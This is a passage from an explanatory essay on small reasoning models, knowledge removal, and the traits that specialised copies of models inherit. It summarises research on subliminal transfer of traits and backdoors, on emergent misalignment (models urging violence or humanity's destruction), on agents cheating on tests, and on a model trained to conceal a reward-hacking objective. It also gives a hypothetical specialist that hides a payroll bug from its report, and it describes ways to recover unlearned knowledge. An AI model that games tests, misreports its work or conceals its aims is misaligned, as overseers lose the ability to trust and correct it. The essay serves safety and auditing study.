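| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Surprisingly, the table helped more with reasoning than with trivia. Cheng and colleagues think it frees the early layers from recognising names and stock phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. They found that the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary one. This supports Karpathy's view that memory work takes up capacity a model could use for reasoning. But the Engram model also did slightly better on trivia, so the result doesn't support the view that knowledge itself is a distraction.

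When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. That is a much sharper division than Goodfire's. But the model had learned to use the table, so switching it off also disrupts the layers that rely on its output. For that reason, the researchers concentrated on these two kinds of test, and their result doesn't show how well the model would reason without its facts.

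The table can't replace the rest of the model either. In smaller trials, the model did best when the table had 20% to 25% of the weights that are idle for any given token. When the table had much more than that, the model had too few experts left for reasoning that depends on context.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Apple that adds different weights to a small model depending on the question. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by similarity, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued to four levels. Each group at the top three levels has its own block of weights. For a question about caesium, the system might fetch one block for science, one for chemistry and one for metals, and attach them to the small "anchor" model, which is always in use.

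Each block trains only on documents in its own group, so pages about football can't overwrite what the chemistry block has learned about caesium. The main anchor had 160 million weights and, for each question, fetched another 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion, or 1/256 of the bank.

The fetched blocks raised the small anchor model's average on tests of specific knowledge from 34.1% to 40.3%, though some of the gain came from extra training. That nearly matched an ordinary model with 410 million weights, which scored 40.9%. The gap was wider on tests that need mainly common knowledge, several of which involve reading a passage. On those, the anchor with its fetched blocks scored 48.7% and the larger model scored 52.3%.

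The gains were largest for rare facts. When the researchers asked a model with 1.4 billion weights for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in its training text, it got 17% right without the memory bank and 83% with it. With the 410-million-weight anchor, blocking access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. A developer could also make specialists this way, by giving one anchor different blocks of the bank.

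Storing facts elsewhere may also improve the anchor itself. The 410-million-weight anchor scored 55.5% on the common-knowledge tests without its fetched blocks, while an ordinary model with the same amount of training scored 53.2%. But the anchor had an extra 50 million general-purpose weights in that test, which may explain some of the difference. Pouransari and colleagues leave improving the anchor's reasoning to future work.

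### How small a good reasoner can be

Karpathy's estimate of a billion weights looks less extreme than it did in 2025, at least for mathematics. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights that scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 46.7%, 20 to 40 points behind the leading models of the time.

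*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 3 billion weights. The researchers started from a small coding model, trained it on worked solutions from much stronger models, and then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The new model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. On 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 76.4%, compared with 78.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion weights. It also passed 96.1% of its attempts at programming contests held in April and May 2026, which were too recent for it to have memorised. It still trailed larger models on GPQA.

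The researchers explain the pattern with what they call the compression-coverage hypothesis. A few methods, such as searching for a solution, checking it and correcting mistakes, apply to a huge number of problems, so they fit into a small model. Facts don't compress this way. Storing the name of one company's chief executive doesn't help a model produce the name of another's, so covering more facts takes more weights.

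The results fit this hypothesis, but they don't show that VibeThinker is a general core. It was trained heavily on mathematics and programming, so it may be a very good specialist in problems with checkable answers. The science scores are also hard to interpret, since GPQA questions require reasoning as well as facts. A fairer test of Karpathy's idea would be to give the model a reference library in a subject it has little information about and measure how much of the gap disappears.

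A model with a billion weights could still store plenty of knowledge for a basic education. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias, cites an estimate that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, or about 250 megabytes for a billion weights. The same line of research found that mixing one part of useful text with seven parts of junk cut the capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20, which supports Karpathy's complaint about the internet.

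### Using the library

A core also has to rely on the text it looks up over the facts stored in its weights. In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, to do this, and named the family "Optimal Cognitive Core". The training set had about 3.25 million questions, each paired with passages. The models had to quote their sources, combine facts from the passages, and refuse to answer if the passages didn't contain enough information.

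One of the paper's examples supplies a text claiming that Charles de Gaulle became the first US president in 2022. Asked who the first president was, a model that relies on the text should answer de Gaulle. To measure how often memory wins, the researchers used

M = P_o / (P_o + P_c)

where P_o is how often the model gives the answer it remembers, and P_c is how often it gives the one in the text. These are the results when all the models write out their reasoning:

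| Model | Questions needing several facts | A harder set | Memory ratio M | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 30.7% | 8.3% | 82.8% |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 60.9% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.4% | 49.3% | 8.5% | 87.0% |

The ratio stayed between 6.9% and 8.5% for all six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Larger models have more knowledge, so they should fall back on memory more often if knowledge were a serious distraction. Training also lowered the ratio without any attempt to delete facts. Both findings support Mowshowitz's explanation of the nanochat problem more than Karpathy's.

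The first two columns also suggest a problem for a very small core. Every model was given the facts in the passages, but the one with 32 billion weights still combined them better. This could be because it reasons better or because it has background knowledge that helps it understand the passages, and the test can't show which. A model that relies on its library also repeats the library's mistakes. If the payroll handbook contains last year's overtime rate, the model will use it.

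Karpathy's core must also detect when it lacks the facts to answer a question. Pleias trained a family of models entirely on artificial text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and about a fifth of the question-writing examples called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. When asked about subjects outside those articles, the largest model, a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion weights, declined to answer 67% of the time, while a comparable model trained on web text declined 7% of the time. When the Pleias model did answer, only 62% of its checkable claims were right, compared with 82% for subjects in the articles. The web-trained model's answers about the outside subjects were 81% correct because its training text covered many more of them.

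So a small model can learn to recognise some of what it doesn't know, but not yet reliably. *Evolve* (2026) describes a system that keeps facts in a store outside a model of 2 to 7 billion weights. For factual questions, the system always searches the store first, because the paper considers small models too unreliable at judging what they know to decide when a search is needed.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a small model to recognise when more thinking won't help because it is missing a fact. The small model then writes a question for a larger model and chooses how powerful and expensive that model should be. The larger model sees only the question. This reverses the usual arrangement with sub-agents, because the small model runs the job and the general model supplies the missing facts.

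## Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Much of the safety case for specialist models assumes that a model can't help with a subject if it has no knowledge of it. This argument fails if the knowledge is still in the weights, if somebody can easily put it back, or if the model can get it from elsewhere, as a small model does when it queries a larger one for a missing fact.

### Absent or only suppressed

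Knowledge is absent when the weights don't hold it, because the model never learned it or later changes destroyed it. It is suppressed when the weights still hold it but the model no longer shows it. In either case, the model fails a test of that knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" that leaves the underlying abilities in place.

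To tell whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, researchers retrain the model briefly on the missing subject and measure how fast the ability returns. A model that learned Korean and was then trained not to use it should recover faster than one that never learned it, because it doesn't have to learn the script, vocabulary and grammar from scratch. The test therefore needs a control model that never saw the subject. If the tested model relearns much faster than the control, some of the knowledge was still there.

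Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a very clean version of this test. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs in both languages, which means reducing

D = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

where p(w) is the probability the control gives to each possible next token w, and q(w) is the bilingual model's probability. D is zero when the two always agree, and it fell almost to zero. The two models now behaved nearly identically, including in how badly they handled Korean. But when the researchers retrained both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model recovered far faster. The same thing happened with a model that had learned multiplication and division. A model can therefore pass every test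 of its answers and still have the skill.

Almost any model can learn almost anything from enough text, so resistance to relearning is a matter of degree. How resistant a model appears also depends on how much retraining the testers do. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that its unlearning method is stable under relearning, citing a drop of only 7.01 to 6.56 in a score for successful forgetting. That test used 15 examples for retraining, while other researchers have used hundreds of millions of tokens.

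### Leaving the knowledge out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and about 8% contained at least two. The strict version of the filter discarded all of these. A milder version, which they used for the last stage of training, kept the flagged documents that a small classifier rated harmless, and this cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

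The standard test of this knowledge has four choices per question, and always picking the longest one scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that doesn't show the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

The researchers then retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this retraining for more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes dangerous text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia-style text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

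O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much training. They think good text on the subject may be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless research datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also weak by current standards. A stronger model might infer some of what the filter removed, a problem Drexler found hard to judge.

Removing entire documents also discards a lot of harmless text, such as an article about growing vegetables in water that might contain one sentence about E. coli. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their best model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000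 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It is unsafe for a specialist to fail this way, since a user might believe the answer. But the token-filtered model was easy to train to refuse. After the same refusal training as the unfiltered model, it refused medical questions about twice as often, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

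### Putting knowledge where developers can delete it

A filter misses whatever its classifier fails to recognise. Gradient routing tries to solve this by letting the model learn the unwanted subject only in weights that developers plan to delete. During training, each piece of text produces adjustments to the weights, and gradient routing blocks some of them depending on the text's subject.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early trial on a model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers picked 20 tokens related to virology and steered what the model learned from them into 80 units in each of eight layers. They deleted those units and then retrained the model on some virology text. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on biology text related to weapons, compared with 0.032 on general web text. The difference remained when they excluded the 20 tokens, so the deletion had removed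 more than the model's knowledge of those tokens.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method in a project with Anthropic and called their version selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for the subject, and applied these rules:

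| Kind of text | Weights the model can use | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only those reserved for biology |
| Labelled as something else | All except those reserved for biology | All except those reserved for biology |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

At the end they set the reserved weights to zero. The second rule prepares the model for this by training it to work without them.

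The last rule gives this method its advantage over filtering. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in biology, an unlabelled article about frogs mostly changes those weights, so deleting them also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled biology text. In a smaller trial with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of Spanish.

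The Wikipedia model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its biology knowledge, the same as a model trained with a strict filter. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles internal signals on the unwanted subject, needed only 50 steps. The masked model needed about 5% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient routing to make specialist models. Each model has a core that is always on and a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on and off gives 16 versions from a single training run. EMO's training, by contrast, let the divisions between subjects form without labels.

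The researchers compared five of these versions with five separately filtered models, which took five times as much computation to train. In models with up to 5 billion weights, the modular versions came close to the filtered ones, and they did better when half the training text had no labels. In that test, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, and the modular one did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. The 60% partly reflects general language ability, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English. A more serious limitation is that the retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject.

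### Suppressing first, then training a fresh student

Filtering and routing have to happen while the general model is being trained, so a company can't use them to narrow a finished model. For that case, Lee and colleagues tried suppressing a skill with ordinary unlearning, then distilling the resulting model into an untrained student network. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so knowledge that no longer affects the teacher's outputs has no obvious way to reach the student.

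In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model that had never learned it. The result depended on the teacher. One unlearning method left its teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, while another left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%. The second teacher's student also relearned the missing skill faster than the first's.

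Training a blank student is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the teacher's weights and then repairing them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added. A larger α slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest settings, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

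The results on a real model were less impressive. When Lee and colleagues used the method to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, relearning slowed, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Other unlearning methods offered about as good a trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's training data. That is plausible, but no one seems to have published a replication on a larger model with a longer repair.

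Companies that already distil small specialist models could add an unlearning step first at little cost. However, they could no longer initialise the student from a pruned copy of the teacher, because the copied weights could still contain the suppressed knowledge.

### How much text brings it back

The newest results are a warning against calling filtered knowledge permanently gone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web text and trained models on the rest. In some models they also added suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting the medical documents the filter had removed. They then retrained all the models on medical papers from the PubMed archive, and counted the tokens each needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

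| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

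Suppression during training helped a great deal, especially in larger models. But every method eventually failed, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the largest model was trained on.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Shilov and colleagues, whose filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to catch up. Biology made up 3.7% of their 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million, so the models had to be trained on nearly two thirds as much biology as the filter had removed, which is close to learning the subject from scratch.

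The way each study judged whether a model had recovered the removed knowledge probably explains much of the difference. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia articles about biology, and their unfiltered model had trained on many similar articles. Glarou and Jaggi tested theirs on medical papers, but their unfiltered model had learned medicine mostly from web pages. A little training on papers teaches a filtered model how papers are written, so it may match the unfiltered model before it has learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions instead, and the effect of filtering lasted much longer in their tests.

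Estimates of filtering's advantage over unlearning vary as well. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as protections added afterwards. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, while undoing token removal took 13 times as much. All these groups found that knowledge left out of training was harder to bring back than knowledge suppressed later. The difference depends on the filter, the model and the test, and nobody has measured it for a leading model.

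### Damage to useful knowledge

Removing one subject from a model usually damages its knowledge of related subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured this using the loss on correct answers to biology questions, which is higher when a model gives those answers a lower probability. At the largest model size, the loss rose by 0.44 with document filtering, 0.59 with document filtering and suppression, 1.01 with token filtering, and 1.13 with RMU. Rathi and Radford, however, had found that token filtering damaged biology knowledge only slightly. General knowledge declined much less than biology knowledge in both studies.

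Roland and colleagues warn that heavily overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate by any method. Making vaccines, for example, takes some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons. The MIT parity networks and DeepSeek-R1 are earlier examples of entangled skills in finished models; DeepSeek-R1 kept most of its mathematical ability after its mathematics experts were removed. Training with a filter avoids having to untangle the weights, but somebody still has to decide which text belongs to which subject.

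A filter can remove harmless documents along with hazardous ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A filter can also let through enough to teach the skill. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from passages quoted in English web pages, even though its developers had tried to train it only on English.

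Even a perfect filter can remove something the job turns out to need. A payroll model trained without medical text might mishandle sick pay if the company's rules treat recovery from surgery differently from chronic illness. Unlearning can make such gaps hard to notice. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models which had unlearned facts about fictional authors made up answers instead of refusing.

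A company can fix a gap like this by putting the missing rule in the model's context. Unfortunately, the same method also restores knowledge that was removed on purpose.

### Getting the knowledge from somewhere else

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read. Circuit breaking protected better against supplied summaries because it disrupted that ability, and models with both protections were the most resistant overall. None of the models withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

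A filtered model with a library may still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one. The researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary, so the test doesn't show that the models could understand a difficult paper. They also point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can use the tool themselves. The model adds danger only if it finds, combines or explains the material better than the person could.

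Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured the effect of search on harmless subjects. They used unlearning to suppress facts about copyrighted books and public figures, then gave the same models tools such as web search. The scores show how closely the answers matched the correct ones:

| Subject | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unlearning, with tools |
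|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

Unlearning lowered the model's score for knowledge of the public figures by less than a quarter. With tools, the model then scored higher than it had before unlearning.

Lin and colleagues include stored memory among the places where an agent can find a fact. If a payroll agent keeps notes between jobs, a summary of an old conversation may still contain an employee's details after the employee's record is deleted, and unlearning those details in the model's weights doesn't remove them from the notes.

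A specialist may regain the most removed knowledge by asking another model. If it can send questions to a general model, it can get any information that model will provide. Removing knowledge from the specialist then offers little protection, and safety depends on the general model's refusals and on whoever monitors the messages. The general model may receive only a short question, without the task behind it, which makes it harder to judge what the answer is for.

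A company that runs its own specialist can block its web access, clear its notes and restrict which other models it can ask. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also keep sensitive facts in a separate database that only trusted users' models can open. These limits on access work only while someone enforces them. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can connect it to a search engine.

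Chen and colleagues tried to build the restraint into the model instead. They trained it with simulated search tools, rewarding it for declining questions about the forgotten subject and for using tools well on other subjects. They penalised it for searching for the forgotten answers or revealing them. This lowered the public-figure score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, but the score on related facts the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. The model could still read and search as before but had learned not to look up the forgotten subject, so its safety now depended on its behaviour as well as its knowledge.

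## What a specialised copy inherits, and why hidden motivations are a separate question

Even if a developer could permanently remove the knowledge a specialist doesn't need, the specialist would still have tendencies that affect how it uses the rest. Suppose a company has two specialists that can repair almost any bug in its payroll code but know little about anything else. One aims to get people's pay right, and the other aims to get its repairs accepted. On most days they produce the same code. Then each writes a repair that passes all the tests but underpays anyone who works a night shift when the clocks go back. The first specialist reports the problem, and the second leaves it out of its report.

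Both specialists get the same score on a test of skill, so the score doesn't show whether either is honest. A test of honesty doesn't measure skill either, since an honest model may know how to make a poison, and someone could get the recipe with a misleading question.

Aims are also harder to test for than skills or knowledge. A model that fixes a bug has shown that it can fix that kind of bug, and developers can check for leftover knowledge by measuring how fast a model relearns a subject. But a hidden aim may affect behaviour only in certain situations, such as when nobody will check the work, so a model could give a thousand good answers and still have one.

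Capability and motivation are still connected, because acting on an aim takes knowledge. A general model that aimed to get its repairs accepted might flatter the manager who reviews them, or search the company's server for the hidden tests. A specialist that knows nothing about managers or servers can do neither. Stripping a model can limit the harm an aim does without removing the aim. But stripping does little to prevent harm within payroll, where the specialist has all the skill it needs to hide a mistake. And if somebody later lets the specialist consult a general model, the specialist can pursue the same aim with far more knowledge.

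Drexler's argument that stripping removes plans works less well for a general tendency, such as seeking approval. A specialist made by fine-tuning or pruning starts with the general model's weights, and so with whatever tendencies those weights produce. A new network trained on the general model's outputs doesn't receive those weights, but it can still pick up some of the general model's tendencies.

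### A fondness for cats in lists of numbers

A model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discard any answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers, commas and spaces.

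Next they take a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", and fine-tune it on 10,000 of these lists without showing it the instruction about cats. Then they ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each. The student often prefers cats. When Nief and colleagues tried wolves with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the best LoRA setting.

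Code and written reasoning can carry traits too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student can also acquire capabilities and backdoors this way. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of their argument begins with a small change d to those weights, which gives the teacher its trait. The change shifts the teacher's output on any text by about Jd, where J is a grid of slopes that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the output. If the student takes one step of training to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

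Δ = η · JᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · Δ = η · ‖Jd‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves partly towards it. This holds whatever the text is about. The argument works only if both models start from the same weights, because otherwise d and J belong to different networks. It also gives only the direction of the change, so we can't use it to predict how strong the trait will become.

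Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the change inside the models. They ran the same prompts with an instruction to love an animal and with a neutral instruction, and averaged the difference in the model's internal signals:

v = average of [ h(trait instruction, prompt) − h(neutral instruction, prompt) ]

Adding v to the signals of an ordinary model makes it behave as if it had received the trait instruction, so researchers call v a steering vector. Training on the number lists gave the student a closely matching vector. Cancelling the student's vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Cancelling the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on an ordinary model's preferences, and students didn't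 acquire a preference for those animals either.

### How much depends on sharing a parent

A model that trains a copy of itself exactly meets the condition in Cloud and colleagues' argument, which is that teacher and student share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much this matters, using versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million weights. Some versions had the same initial weights but saw their training text in a different order, and others had different initial weights. For each student trained on numbers generated by a biased teacher, they trained a control on numbers from an unbiased model.

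| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same finished model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared parent therefore makes a very large difference but is not necessary. This counts against the explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher as essentially a random network and concludes that the student must start from the same weights.

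An unrelated student lost most of its advantage when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, as many distilled models do. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the preference passed through the probabilities of animal names, even though the training text contained no animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the calculation, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to a larger one, but some still passed between copies of the same model. A company worried about inherited traits would do best to choose an unrelated student and train it only on finished text.

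Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA. In their experiments it was weak when the LoRA rank was very low or very high, and it vanished when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get it when retraining all the weights, though only in the very small Pythia model. Even if subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, that isn't very reassuring, because people and AI agents both commonly use LoRA to make specialists.

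The effect also depends on the instructions the student receives. One student was trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same instructions, but in only 0.9% when the instructions called it Qwen. A trait this sensitive may never appear in practice. But if a company tests its payroll specialist with one set of instructions and deploys it with another, the test may miss a trait that does appear in practice.

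Testers may also look for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher model that favours emerald can increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and a preference for owls is very different from a plan to deceive anyone. Still, they show that reading the training data isn't enough to find out what a specialist will inherit. This is less of a problem for Drexler's bare learners if they start from a different design and learn from text that people wrote.

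### Narrow training with wide effects

A specialised copy can also develop tendencies that the original model never showed. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

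Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters for specialists because most of them are made by fine-tuning on narrow data. A company's collection of old payroll repairs, for example, might include hundreds that leave passwords exposed in the code. Researchers have also caused emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice and by rewarding them for cheating on harmless tasks. AI agents that train specialists have cheated on tests, so an agent might fill the training data with repairs that pass the tests without fixing the fault, and the resulting specialist could be misaligned as well as incompetent.

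Harmless training data can also have odd effects. Nief and colleagues mention models that learned old-fashioned names for birds and then sometimes answered like people from an earlier century.

It is hard to say how often a misaligned model misbehaves. In most studies, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers calculate

misalignment rate = coherent answers that score below 30 for alignment / all coherent answers

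The result depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and there are often fewer than fifty questions. A model that has simply become worse at answering can also look misaligned.

Domingues and colleagues built a test with 3,202 items. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, which is strong evidence that the bad answers cause the effect, not fine-tuning alone. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. Earlier research had found that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice produces models that give dangerous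 recommendations.

One explanation is that the general model already contains the bad character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that narrow training strengthens. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and weakening one in a misaligned model returned the rate almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates these patterns, they found stories about villains and domination.

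On this account, a model trained on insecure code may be imitating the sort of character who would write it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a related argument that models learn to misbehave in general more easily than on one task alone. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. So a specialised copy can inherit a tendency that was present but not visible in the original model.

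If the villain comes from stories in the general model's training data, removing those stories before the narrow training might help. Taking away knowledge would then also take away a motive, but these studies didn't test this. Other explanations give more weight to the intentions the training data implies, or to the training process, and researchers haven't settled which is right.

The evidence on repairing these models is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the damage. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently instant recovery depended largely on the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Domingues and colleagues also cite models that passed the standard tests after such repairs but still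 misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. A company that accidentally makes a bad specialist would be wiser to clean the data and start again from the parent model.

### Finding an aim that a model conceals

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a motivation they knew nothing about. The researchers taught a model that reward models, which score answers during training, have 52 biases, all of them invented. One was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, so it added chocolate to recipes even when this ruined the dish. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

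Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI investigators that can play it repeatedly. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search tool for the training data and software for interpreting the model's internal signals.

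A company might not have the data, or no single piece of it may have caused the aim. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to read a model's internal signals directly. One copy of the model turns the signals into a written explanation, and another tries to reconstruct the signals from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the explanation has to contain information about the signals.

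Investigators using this tool found the hidden motivation in a similarly trained Claude Haiku 3.5 between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. With other tools, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. The tool's explanations can contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them with other methods.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure for a different task in *Split Personality Training*. They trained a LoRA add-on to review a model's answers honestly, and switched it on only after the model had answered. On a copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the add-on caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited an invented bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. Without the add-on, the model admitted to none. An ordinary version of the same Llama model, given only the answers, caught 46.1%.

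The add-on can evidently use information inside the model that an outside reader doesn't have. In one review, it explained that it had mentioned a country's population because its reward model rewarded that. But it judged single answers, half of which were bad, while the investigators had to work out an unknown objective from scratch.

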